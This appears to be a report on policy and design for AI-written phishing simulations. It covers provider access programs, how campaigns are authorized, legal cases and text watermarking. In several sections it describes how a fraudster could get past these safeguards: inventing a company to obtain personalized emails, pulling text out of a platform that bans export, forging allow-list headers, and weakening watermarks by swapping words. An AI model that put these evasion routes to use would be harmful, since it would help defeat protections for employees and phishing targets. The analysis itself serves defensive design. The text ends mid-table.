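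The team shouldn't need either program for most of its simulations, since a model can reasonably write a generic payroll email for an unverified user. It needs verification mainly for personalized messages, where the rules are least clear. Acceptance would prove only that the team is a genuine security team, not that the employer has agreed to a particular campaign.

### A vendor with many clients

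A vendor that sells AI-written phishing simulations has more trouble qualifying, first because Anthropic asks security firms for proof of skill in finding flaws or testing systems. The vendor may employ excellent writers and trainers but have no accredited testers and no record of discovering flaws. Defense Access does not require such proof, but it may not cover the vendor's work.

If the vendor gets into the program anyway, its staff could run a managed service in which they use Claude to write ten payroll emails, check them and send them to a client. This fits Anthropic's rules if phishing content is acceptable at all. It works much less well when each recipient gets a different email, because reviewing emails for 4,000 people at one minute each takes an employee about 67 hours.

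A constrained product could avoid that labor by automatically writing an email for each employee and sending it. But a careful client wants to read the emails first, and Anthropic does not let clients of such a product see the model's raw output. Anthropic does not define "raw", so the vendor would have to ask whether an email still counts as raw after its software has checked and formatted it. The employees who receive the email will also read it. The rule suits a program for scanning code, but here it conflicts with the client's legitimate wish to approve what its staff receive.

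If the vendor adds a text box where clients can type "write an email from our finance director about the merger", the product becomes unconstrained, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for unconstrained products. OpenAI's partner program also favors products that limit what clients can ask for. A menu of topics, difficulty levels and departments would fit these programs better and still give most clients what they need.

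Anthropic has another route that might suit this business. Users of some outside products built on Claude can apply for Defense or Red Team Access themselves and link their approval to the product. Sam's employer would then pass Anthropic's checks and use its own approval inside the vendor's software. The advantage is that Anthropic would know the organization whose staff would receive the emails. However, an earlier version of the rules gives coding tools as the main example of such products, and Anthropic may or may not accept a simulation platform.

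Without special approval, the vendor can still try to build its product on a model with ordinary safeguards. The vendor must follow the general usage policy, and its software must handle refusals, for example by falling back on a stock template.

### Who gets in

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that limiting access gives defenders a useful head start but complains that it favors companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts. Those companies depend on free software maintained by volunteers, who have no such budgets.

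The first list of members supports the complaint. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organizations that had joined by April. All are American companies, and eight are large financial firms such as Citi and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI chose which names to publicize, so they may not be typical of the hundreds of teams it planned to admit. It gave no breakdown of members by size or country.

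OpenAI said in April that it did not think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that it would use clear, objective criteria. The principle is sound, but its current criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Assessing that requires judgement, and a bank or a major security vendor will meet the criterion more easily than a school district. The limits on individuals also don't depend on how trustworthy a particular person is.

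Objective checks can also fail honest people. In the forum post *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified tester who looks for flaws for rewards, reported that OpenAI's identity check kept failing and restarting. In another post, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, someone who had been a member for more than a month reported losing access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's support staff blamed a technical fault and told the member to reapply, but the new check found the member ineligible, and support said they could not change the result. Two forum complaints aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but they show why an automated check needs a person who can correct it.

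OpenAI has tried to reduce the cost of access. It began with $10 million in credits, which went first to four specialist security companies, and its *Daybreak* page now advertises $1 billion. *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and maintainers of free software, but does not guarantee them access to any model. The credits help qualifying groups that cannot pay, but not individuals who want Daybreak Red.

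Anthropic's requirements also favor established organizations, particularly those in rich countries. Audits and certificates cost money, and the testing accreditations it gives as examples include CHECK, a British government scheme, and FedRAMP, an American one. A firm in Kenya could still qualify by finding a software flaw and getting public credit for it, which takes skill more than money, but that option would not help a firm that specializes in phishing simulations much.

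Anthropic explained in an earlier version of its October rules that it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that access could be diverted or that someone could compel the applicant to hand it over. It is also cautious about firms that work mainly for the military, intelligence services or police. These are real concerns when a model can write exploits for software used by millions of people, and even an honest company may have to obey its government. But this approach means Anthropic may turn down a trustworthy firm because of where it operates.

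The same concerns apply much less to phishing. A government that wants personalized phishing emails can produce them with an open-weight model, as the researchers in Braunschweig did. The organizations that would gain most from cheap help are also likely to be too small to afford a simulation vendor.

The illustrative numbers in the previous section suggest how strict a check for phishing would have to be. There were 19 honest requesters for every dishonest one, and the model needed a ratio of at least 30 to 1 before it wrote a personalized message. If 95% of honest applicants pass the check, then:

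> 19 × 0.95 ÷ (share of fraudsters who pass) > 30

The check is good enough if it lets through no more than about 60% of fraudsters. A tenfold safety margin lowers the limit to 6%. For an exploit that could do 100 times as much harm, the limit would be 0.6% without that margin, if the other numbers stayed the same.

These figures are guesses, and fraudsters will get better at passing any check that stays the same. Still, they suggest that a provider could set much easier requirements for phishing simulations than for writing exploits. It could verify the business and the applicant's work email address, limit the number of messages and monitor the account, without requiring a hacking certification or a security audit. Neither company offers a tier like this, so a small employer that wants a personalized simulation has to apply to a program designed for security professionals who break into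 computers.

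## Tying each campaign to a target that has agreed to it

A tester who passes every check in a verified-access program can still send emails to people whose employer never agreed to a test. Campaign authorization is meant to prevent this by linking each campaign to an organization that has the right to approve it. Companies that sell phishing simulations faced this problem before AI models wrote their emails, because a service that sends convincing phishing emails to any address would be useful to criminals. These companies rely on contracts, proof of control over an email domain, fixed lists of recipients, and limits on where a message can go.

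### What a signed scope of work proves

A scope of work is a document in which a client agrees to a test and sets its limits, such as the people, methods and dates it covers. It is evidence that someone agreed, but that person may not have had authority over everything the test affects.

In September 2019, two testers from the security firm Coalfire Labs tried to break into a county courthouse in Iowa under a signed contract with the state's court system, according to Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020). They still went to jail, charged with burglary and possessing burglary tools, and it took about four months to clear them. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) recall in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the court system had authorized physical tests at five locations. Their lawyer adds that, before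 their ordeal began, six law enforcement officials had told them they were free to go. Diaz (2026) reports in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the defendants in the testers' lawsuit agreed in January 2026 to pay $600,000, more than six years after the arrest.

A phishing test can go wrong in the same way when the client who approves it cannot speak for the owner of the system it imitates. In August 2018, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) called in federal law enforcement over a website that imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, its national voter database. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that a contractor hired by Michigan Democrats had built the site. The state party's chairman told CyberScoop that his organization had approved the simulation. But the DNC ran the database, and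 its security chief, Bob Lord, called the test unauthorized.

A model provider would have trouble spotting such a problem in an uploaded contract, and a fraudster could also forge the contract. The provider could call the organization on a number it found independently and ask who owns each system involved. That may be worthwhile for a large operation, but it is a lot of work for a quarterly staff test.

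### Proof of control over an email domain

Software can check one part of the authorization by itself. Every email domain has public DNS records, which tell other computers where to deliver its mail. Only someone who manages the domain can change these records.

KnowBe4 uses these records to decide whom a customer can target. A new customer can initially email only addresses at the domain it signed up with, according to KnowBe4's *Managing Multi-Domain Environments*. To add another domain, the customer copies a unique line of text from its account into the domain's DNS records, where KnowBe4 checks for it. A thief cannot add Sam's employer this way without taking over its DNS records, and a thief who could do that would have little need for a simulation platform. KnowBe4 uses the same check for partners that manage several clients' accounts, so a testing firm needs each client's help.

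Sophos, another security company, introduced domain verification after finding that customers could include people outside their organization in a campaign. It describes these cases as inadvertent, but the same gap would have let a customer target outsiders on purpose.

The strength of the check varies. Trend Micro looks for the DNS record each time a customer starts a simulation, so a client can withdraw permission by deleting the record. But Trend Micro also lets unverified users email up to five people, which is enough for spear phishing. One of its error messages indicates that these recipients must at least share the domain of the user's own account, and its settings guide requires verification before any sending. Cyvatar describes a weaker method, where the platform emails a code to one account at the target domain. Any employee can pass that check, and so can a criminal who has stolen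 one employee's password.

Even a DNS record proves only that someone who manages the domain agreed to connect it to the platform. That person may have done so years ago and know nothing about this week's campaign. A KnowBe4 customer can also add subdomains without a new record, so a university's record might cover a hospital with its own management. And some people with addresses at a domain may not be employees, such as an internet company's customers or a university's former students.

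### Fixed recipients and internal delivery

Microsoft limits recipients to the customer's own user accounts. An administrator can choose individuals or groups, or upload a list of addresses. Microsoft's *Attack simulation training deployment considerations and FAQ* explains that the software then removes guests, inactive users and anyone who belongs to another organization's account. An administrator therefore can't reach strangers by uploading their addresses. The software turns groups into a list of individual names when the administrator saves the simulation.

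It then puts the messages directly into the customer's Microsoft 365 mailboxes instead of sending them as ordinary email. If the customer keeps mailboxes on its own servers, the messages go there by ordinary email. Either way, they initially reach only the customer's own mailboxes.

GoPhish, the free program mentioned earlier, has none of these limits. Users run it on their own computers, upload any list of addresses and connect it to any mail server that will accept their messages. No company reviews the campaign before it goes out, and because the code is open, a criminal could remove any check that the developers added. An honest tester can still get permission, but the program works without it.

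| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed scope of work | Someone agreed to the test described, if the document is genuine | Whether that person had authority over everyone and everything affected |
| DNS record | Someone who manages the domain connected it to the platform | Whether anyone approved this campaign, and whether the recipients are employees |
| Code sent to one mailbox | The user can read that mailbox | Whether anyone in charge knows about the test |
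| Fixed recipient list | Nobody can add recipients later | Whether the approver looked at the names |
| Internal delivery | The platform sends only to the customer's own users | Where recipients forward the message, and who copies the text |

None of these checks covers the wording of the message. To authorize a campaign fully, the approver would have to see the final text, the recipients and the date together, and any later change would have to cancel the approval. Approving a single template this way might take five minutes.

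### Controlling delivery instead of text

These checks suggest that a provider could let the model write phishing emails only inside a platform that sends to approved domains and does not let users export the text. The model's ability to recognize an honest request would then matter less, because a dishonest user could not send the email to a victim. Existing platforms already have some of these features. Microsoft's *Payloads in Attack simulation training*, for example, describes how customers can create their own simulated messages within its tool.

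Suppose Sam's employer uses such a platform to test the 60 people in its accounts department. The mail administrator has added the DNS record and connected the staff directory. A member of the security team selects the department and asks for an email about the new payroll system. The model writes one for each person, using only names, job titles and managers from the directory. The platform adds links to its own harmless page, then shows the emails and the list of names to the head of human resources, who approves the campaign for Friday. The platform delivers the emails to the 60 mailboxes that day.

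The ban on exporting is the easiest part to get around. The head of human resources has to read the emails before approving them, and anyone who can read an email can photograph or retype it. Microsoft's tool has a button that sends a sample to the administrator's inbox, which is useful for checking the layout but would also let the administrator get the text out of the tool.

If the platform showed the approver only a few examples, harmful messages might go unnoticed. In the Braunschweig experiment, the models wrote about 3,300 personalized emails. Czybik and colleagues reviewed every email by hand and removed four with inappropriate content, which they suspect the models had hallucinated. A reviewer who read a random 50 of the 3,300 would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the four.

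A more serious weakness is that a thief can invent a company. He registers a domain for a few dollars, adds the DNS record and creates a mailbox for an imaginary employee with the name, job and manager of a real accounts clerk at another firm. The platform writes a personalized email and delivers it to the thief, who copies it, changes the link and sends it to the real clerk. Every check has worked correctly, because the thief does control the domain and has agreed to the test.

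This trick works much less well at scale. To get emails for 4,000 real people, the thief would need to list 4,000 fake employees at a newly registered company, and the platform would probably notice. The platform could also charge for each mailbox or require a domain to have a history of normal use. Delivery control therefore does little to stop a determined criminal from getting a single email, but it makes mass personalization harder, which is where a model would help a criminal's email campaign most.

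A criminal might also take over a real administrator's account and use it to put messages into employees' mailboxes without having to get past the spam filter. Limiting him to harmless links would stop him from collecting passwords, but he could still email the accounts department to ask for payment to a new bank account or give a phone number to call. The platform would also have to control bank details and phone numbers, and require approval from a second person whose account the criminal has not stolen.

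The design is also hard to extend beyond email, especially to live conversation, which is probably the service that would help a criminal most. A phone number has no DNS record that an employer can edit, and many employees take work calls on their own phones. A platform could limit calls to numbers that the employer owns, but nobody could approve the exact words beforehand, because the model can adapt to whatever the employee says.

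### Employees who never agreed

A campaign can pass every technical check and still upset the people who receive it. On 14 December 2020, employees of the internet company GoDaddy got an email, apparently from the company's own domain, that promised a $650 holiday bonus and asked for their details. Two days later, the security chief told those who had responded that they had failed a phishing test and must repeat their training. The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020) reports that about 500 people failed and that the company had laid off or reassigned hundreds of employees during the pandemic. Tribune Publishing, a newspaper company, had apologized in September 2020 for a similar test that promised bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000.

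GoDaddy also apologized. A spokesman told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today" but that the company needed to be more sensitive. Criminals promise bonuses, and employees who have never seen such a lure may be more likely to fall for it. But employers can test whether staff will click with gentler lures, such as the vacation notice in the San Diego trial, which worked very well without offering anyone money.

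On Sunday, 18 August 2024, the security team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent staff a more frightening simulated phishing email, with the subject line "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". It claimed that an employee had caught the virus on a visit to South Africa. The university's health center had to publish a correction the same day, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024).

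Lookout Santa Cruz, a local news site, interviewed Alicia Riley, a professor who studies deaths from infectious disease. She believed the email at first, and when she reported it, she got a reply with the "good news" that she had identified a simulation. She objected that the story about South Africa added to misinformation and racism around outbreaks. The university's security chief apologized for causing panic and potentially undermining trust in public health messages. Staff who remember the false alarm may later hesitate over a real warning.

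*Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* (Hughey, 2024) reports that the Ebola simulation was based on a real incident. Evidence that criminals use a story is therefore not enough reason to send it to staff. The employer should also consider what staff might do if they believe it, such as calling a doctor or spending a bonus that does not exist.

Asking each employee to approve the message would ruin the test, but an employer can ask staff representatives instead. The training program that included the Braunschweig experiment had formal approval from the university's administration and its staff committee, and the researchers also worked with data protection officers. The administration and staff representatives insisted on the advance warning, so employees knew in general what they might receive. The researchers analyzed clicks only in aggregate.

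A personalized email that appears to come from Sam's colleague uses the name of someone who may not have agreed either. Check Point's *Security Awareness Training* describes a setting that stops its AI-personalized simulations from impersonating colleagues. The company suggests it for organizations where such messages could raise legal or cultural concerns, but impersonation is on by default. A cautious platform would turn impersonation off by default and ask for a second approval of emails about pay, layoffs or illness.

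### Impersonated brands and outside contacts

An employer can approve an imitation of its own payroll department, but not of Facebook. In 2018, Wombat Security Technologies, part of the simulation vendor Proofpoint, registered five addresses for its simulations, including facbook-login.com and instagrarn.org. Anyone who visited one saw a page explaining that the site was a harmless part of a training program. Facebook objected, then brought a complaint to the arbitration center of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Proofpoint argued that its training helped Facebook by teaching people to recognize imitations.

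In WIPO's *Facebook, Inc. and Instagram, LLC v. WhoisGuard Protected* (2021), the panelist accepted that Proofpoint ran a legitimate business but ordered it to give up all five addresses. He found "bad faith", which does not require malice under these rules. Facebook had never given permission, and the addresses brought visitors to a page whose main link led to Proofpoint's commercial website.

Proofpoint then asked an American court to declare that it had not broken US trademark law, as Law Street Media's *No Catch* reports. *Proofpoint drops lawsuit, transfers phishing domains to Facebook* (Cimpanu, 2021) reports that the company later dropped the case and transferred the addresses. The court therefore never settled the question. The WIPO decision covers only web addresses, and it relied partly on the commercial link and the lack of a statement that Facebook wasn't involved. An employer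 that mentions Facebook in an email but uses a neutral address might have a better case, but it would still lack Facebook's permission.

The organization being imitated may also have to deal with the consequences. In February 2014, a US Army commander sent a fake alert about the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement fund for federal employees, to fewer than 100 people. Defense One's *Out-of-control Army phishing test results in new guidelines* (2014) reports that many recipients forwarded it to warn their colleagues, and it eventually reached thousands of people. Apparently nobody clicked the link or gave away personal information.

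Nobody had told the retirement fund about the Army's phishing test, so when worried savers began contacting its call center, the fund's staff spent days tracing the email. According to Nextgov's *It Took Feds 13 Days to Unravel a TSP Cyber Hoax* (2014), the Pentagon took 13 days to confirm that the Army was responsible. An Army official then told the fund that the exercise had been authorized. That may have been true within the military, but the fund, which served 4.6 million people and had suffered a real data breach three years earlier, had not agreed to it. Afterwards, Army commanders had to get approval before running such tests.

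Keeping delivery inside one organization would not have prevented this. Microsoft notes that its systems treat a simulated message as normal email once an employee forwards it, so the copy can go anywhere. A tester can limit the damage by telling the imitated organization beforehand and giving it a contact. Lord made the same point after the false alarm over VoteBuilder. If the imitated organization objects, the tester should choose another story.

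### How the law treats simulation material

The *Fraud Act 2006*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, distinguishes a simulation from fraud mainly by what the people involved know and intend. Someone who makes a false representation commits fraud only if they act dishonestly and intend to gain money or property, to cause a loss or to expose someone to the risk of one. An employer that tests an employee with a simulated phishing email intends none of these outcomes.

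The Act also makes it a crime to make or supply an "article" for fraud, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or to possess one, punishable by up to five. An article can be electronic data, so the text of a phishing email could count. To convict a supplier, prosecutors must show that the supplier knew the article was designed or adapted for fraud, or intended it to be used that way. According to Solicitors Journal, possession is a crime only if someone plans to use the article for fraud, though that person does not have to be the one who has it. Sam's payroll email is therefore lawful on the security team's computer, but a team member who sold it to a known thief could face prosecution.

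The Computer Misuse Act is a greater concern for a company that supplies many customers. Section 3A, one of the Act's *Computer misuse offences*, covers anyone who supplies an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for offences such as unauthorized access to a computer. The maximum sentence is two years. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance tells prosecutors that suspicion alone is not enough. They should consider whether the article has widespread legitimate uses and how much care the supplier took over who would use it, for example by sending it only to vetted security professionals instead of posting it openly. Records of campaign authorization would help a supplier show this care. The guidance adds that prosecutors can also charge phishing under the Fraud Act.

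In the United States, federal wire fraud law similarly requires a scheme to defraud, which a genuine simulation lacks. Under some state laws, permission from the imitated organization matters more. California's Anti-Phishing Act of 2005 forbids using the internet to ask people for identifying information while posing as a business without that business's approval. A simulated bank login page that asks Sam for a password seems to fit that description unless the bank has agreed, even if Sam's employer has approved the test and nobody keeps the password.

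## Marking simulation material so that it can be recognized and traced

An approved campaign still sends convincing phishing emails to people who can forward or copy them. If the material is marked, the target's mail filter can recognize the test and let it in. A bank or another company that later receives a copy can find out that it came from a simulation, and a model provider can trace a fraudulent message to the account that generated it.

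These purposes need different marks. A mark that lets a message through a mail filter has to be hard to forge, but it can disappear once the message has arrived. Leaked material needs a mark that survives copying and that outsiders can check. Tracing needs a mark that identifies one account, and the customer will not want strangers to be able to read it.

### Getting a test through the mail filter

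An allow-list tells a mail filter which messages to deliver without the usual checks. The security team can list the internet addresses of the simulation platform's mail servers, or it can list a header, a line of technical information that mail programs normally hide. The platform might add this one to every test:

> X-Phishing-Test: 7f3c91

A rule that lets messages through based on this header alone is dangerous. Anyone who receives a test can read the header in the message's source, and a criminal who gets a copy can add the same header to a real phishing email. The filter will then let that email through, so the organization is easier to attack than before it started testing.

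Server addresses are harder to fake, but a vendor may send many customers' campaigns from the same servers. A criminal with an account there could send phishing emails from the same trusted addresses unless the vendor checks who controls each target domain.

A digital signature is safer than either. The platform signs each message with a private key, and the filter checks the signature with the matching public key. Ordinary email already has such a system, DKIM, in which a domain publishes its public key in its DNS records. If a thief changes a signed link, the signature no longer matches. If the platform also signs the campaign number, Sam's address and an expiry date, a thief with a copy can only send Sam the same harmless email again before Friday.

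A visible mark can also spoil the test. An employee who notices that every simulation has the same header can write an inbox rule that moves them all to a folder, and may then look very alert in the results. The mail server can prevent this by deleting the header after accepting the message. Microsoft's tool avoids the problem when it puts messages directly into cloud mailboxes.

### Links and pages that identify a campaign

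Simulation platforms need to record who clicked, so they can give each recipient a link with a different random code. A table on the platform's server connects each code to the campaign, the recipient and the time of sending. The code also works well as a mark, because it works in even the shortest email and, if it is long enough, will practically never match another by chance.

The code stays the same when Sam forwards the email, so an outsider who follows the link can reach a page that explains the test and names someone to call. Such a page would have spared the retirement fund its long search for the source of the US Army's fake alert. The code should be meaningless to anyone without the table, because a link that contains Sam's readable address reveals it to everyone who gets a copy.

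Security software also opens links to check them, as it did in San Diego, so a visit from an unfamiliar place does not prove a leak.

The platform can also mark the imitation login page by making it load a tiny invisible file from the platform's server. If a thief copies the whole page to another website, each visit to the copy requests the same file, and the request can reveal the copy's address. A thief who reads the code can quickly delete the line that loads the file, but one who copies pages in bulk may not check for it.

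Unique links are much less useful against someone who steals the email. The original link leads only to a harmless page, so the thief has to replace it, which removes the mark. To survive this, a mark has to be in the email's wording.

### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it often has several good options. Sam's email could begin "we are moving payroll" or "we are switching payroll". A text watermark uses a secret key to influence many such choices, leaving a pattern that a detector with the key can find.

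*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the green-list method, in which software divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model picks each token. The division looks random but depends on the preceding text, so the detector can reconstruct it later. The "hard" version forbids red tokens, while the "soft" version only makes green tokens somewhat more likely, so the model can still write "Friday" when the payroll system changes on Friday, even if that word is on the red list.

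To test a passage, the detector counts the green tokens and works out how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

> z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number on the green list, and γ is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance variation. Suppose that γ is 0.25 and the watermark raises the green share to 40%:

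| Tokens | Expected by chance | Green tokens found | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 25 | 40 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 100 | 160 | 6.9 |

At a threshold of 4, the detector flags the 400-token text but not the other two. It needs about 134 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Sam's payroll email has 33 words, or about 40 tokens, and the detector would flag it only if at least 21 of those tokens were green.

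The 40% is also high for an email with so many fixed parts, such as Sam's name, the day and "Human Resources". If the green share were only 33%, the detector would need about 470 tokens. The hard version can work with as few as 16 tokens, but it forbids many of the words the writer needs.

At a threshold of 4, a detector wrongly flags about 32 in a million unmarked texts. At that rate, scanning UC San Diego Health's 30 million emails a month would raise about 950 false alarms. The real number could be higher, because the formula uses an approximation that is less accurate for short texts. An exact calculation for 40 tokens gives about 175 false alarms per million.

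Combining messages makes a watermark easier to detect. If a suspicious sender has written to four employees and each 40-token email is different, the detector can treat the emails as one 160-token text, which gives a z of about 4.4. Extra copies of the same email don't help, because they repeat the same token choices. Watermarks are therefore better at exposing a mass campaign of individually written emails than a single message to an accounts clerk.

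### SynthID-Text and newer methods

The green-list method makes some words more common than they would otherwise be in the model's output. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is designed to avoid this by choosing each token through a small tournament. Suppose the model assigns "moving" and "switching" equal probability. It draws two candidates at random. Half the time it draws one of each, and the key determines which wins. If the key favors "moving" at this point in the text, that word is chosen 75% of the time instead of 50%. The key may favor "switching" after a different phrase, so neither word becomes more common overall. A real tournament has several rounds. The detector uses the key to check whether the words in a passage tend to be winners.

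Desyatirikov (2026) explains in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that SynthID-Text leaves a token choice unmarked if the few tokens before it have already appeared in the same text. A version that also checks the user's request for those tokens would leave passages copied from the request unmarked. If a security team pasted in an old template and asked for small changes, that version might mark very little of the result.

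OpenAI announced its own text-watermarking method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. At that false-alarm rate, screening the San Diego hospital's mail would produce 300,000 false alarms a month.

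On 2 December, the French company Mistral published a method with a much lower rate of false alarms. According to Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the method detects 91% to 95% of 256-token texts with a target of one false alarm in a thousand, and outperforms SynthID-Text and textGrain in the same tests. But 256 tokens is about six times the length of Sam's email. Even in research on short texts, "short" often means longer than a typical phishing email. The shortest passages in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) have 300 tokens.

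### What rewriting does to a watermark

Anyone can weaken a text watermark by changing words. The green list for each token depends on what comes before it, so a single change can remove the evidence from several tokens. Take the 400-token example again, and assume that someone replaces tokens at random:

| Tokens replaced | z if each list depends on one earlier token | z if it depends on four |
|---|---|---|
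| None | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 25% | 3.9 | 1.6 |

OpenAI's tests of textGrain show a similar drop in detection. The detection rate for 400-token texts was 92% before editing, 66% after 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after 25% were replaced, according to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a report from a Chinese science newspaper (Fan [樊], 2026). A thief can have another model choose the synonyms.

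Some newer methods tie the mark to the meaning of the text instead of the exact words. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports the best detection after translation among the methods it compares, but only competitive results after paraphrasing. That could help if a gang translates one good English email into ten languages, though a 40-token email would still give the detector little text to work with.

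### Which companies mark their text today

Anthropic already watermarks simulation text because it watermarks nearly everything Claude writes. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic applies text watermarks worldwide to the output of 19 models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The marks may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes certain settings that control the randomness of the output. Google uses the SynthID watermark in Gemini, according to CEPA's *AI’s Rubberstamp*.

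OpenAI has been more cautious. Rijo reports that in October it planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Business customers using its API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. A simulation vendor that builds on OpenAI's API may therefore be sending unmarked emails.

None of these watermarks distinguishes a simulation from any other AI-written text. If Sam's security team, a thief, and a manager writing an honest memo all use Claude, all three texts carry the same kind of mark. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude even marks text it has only proofread, although Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says a few corrections may be too little to detect. A filter that blocked every marked email would therefore block many legitimate ones. A filter that trusted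 marked emails would be worse, since a criminal could get past it by using a chatbot.

Outsiders also have trouble detecting the marks. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, and for selected companies that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI's detector is open only to approved researchers and expert organizations. A hospital that receives a suspicious email may therefore have no detector to check it with.

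A mail filter cannot easily detect a watermark without the key, because it needs a faster method than the keyless test that Desyatirikov tried on Claude. The test asked the model to copy a number and then choose one of four words, to see whether the number affected the choice. The first ten versions did not detect a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found an effect in Fable and none in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules that Desyatirikov had set in advance. Anthropic later marked the other two models, and one of them then showed an effect of the same size, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation.

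### What the law requires

These companies are marking text now mainly because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Its second paragraph requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so both deadlines have now passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

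The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires its signatories to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens but exempts "very short text". It also lets them restrict text detectors to verified experts, since the results can be misleading.

Article 50(2) makes no exception for security tests, so in principle it applies to AI-written simulation emails. In practice, a signatory does not have to watermark an email as short as Sam's. A longer email, such as a two-page message about a merger, needs a mark, but readers cannot see it, so the test still works.

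William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* describes a narrow exception for some business systems, but it covers strictly technical output that only a restricted group of professionals can see. An email to the whole accounts department would be a poor fit.

The duty to mark applies to the AI system's providers, which may include the simulation vendor as well as the company that trained the model. Anthropic tells businesses that build on Claude to determine what Article 50 requires of their own products. The vendor can rely on the model's watermark but remains responsible for complying. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an employer that only uses the system has a different duty, to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. That duty does not cover a payroll email to Sam, which fits neither category.

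The European Commission has also written guidelines on Article 50. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, says the guidelines will formally apply only when translations into all EU languages are ready.

CEPA reports that the United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content and that California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. China requires visible labels, which would be a problem for phishing tests if the rule covered them.

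### Marks in images and voices

Images and recordings are easier to mark than short emails because they contain far more data. The EU code requires both a digitally signed note in the file's metadata and a watermark in the picture or sound itself. OpenAI has used both for images since May 2026. Its tools for checking images and audio are open to the public, unlike its text detector. Anthropic attaches a signed note to image files that Claude produces, but a screenshot removes it.

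Simulation teams could use these marks for a fake invoice, a logo or a video of the chief executive. They help less with a live phone call, because a call has nowhere to attach a signed note, and the person who answers has to record it before anyone can look for a watermark. By then a real victim may have given away a password.

Voices and videos also face stricter disclosure rules. Under Article 50, people must be told that a deepfake is artificial no later than when they first see or hear it. An employer in the EU that plays its staff a fake message from their chief executive would have to tell them at once that it is fake. A general warning a week earlier, like the one in Braunschweig, might not be enough.

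An AI agent that talks to employees by phone raises a similar problem, because Article 50(1) requires the provider to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) list exceptions for law enforcement and for cases where it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI. A test that depends on fooling the employee fits neither exception, so a European security team should get legal advice before running one.

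### Finding the account that produced a message

A general watermark cannot identify a criminal's account. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor the key contains anything that identifies a user, an organization or a chat. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark.

A provider could give each customer a different key so that the watermark identifies the customer. The detector would then have to try every key, and each attempt is another chance of a false match. With 1,000 customers and a threshold of 4, an unmarked text would have about a 3% chance of matching at least one key. To bring the overall risk back to 32 in a million, the provider would have to raise the threshold to about 5.4. In the green-list example, the text would then need about 240 tokens instead of 134, so this kind of watermark works worst on the short emails that phishers send.

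Logs are better for tracing. If a bank's customer reports a phishing email and the bank passes the text to a model provider, the provider can search its stored outputs, find the account that received the same words, and review that account's other requests.

The search should tolerate small changes. One way to do this is to break the email into overlapping runs of five words and look for matching runs. Sam's email has 29 runs, of which 27 still match if a thief changes only the name "Sam", but none match if the thief changes every fourth word. The provider can also compare meanings, which works better on reworded copies but may also turn up hundreds of innocent emails about moving to a new payroll system.

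Even an exact match proves only which account produced the text. The account may belong to a security tester whose email a thief copied from an employee's inbox. Before closing the account, the provider should ask who received the email and whether the tester's platform has a record of the campaign. The platform's log can show when the approved version went out and to whom.

Logging also reduces privacy. Under the EU code, logs are an optional addition to watermarks and cover only the model's output, and signatories should let users control how long that output is kept. If a customer has zero data retention, the provider has no logs to search. This is a good reason to require retention for users with verified access to personalized phishing, as long as the provider keeps the employees' details secure and deletes them after a reasonable time.

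### Which marks survive a theft

What happens to Sam's email after it leaves the simulation largely determines which marks still work:

| What happens to the email | Unique link | Text watermark | Provider's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
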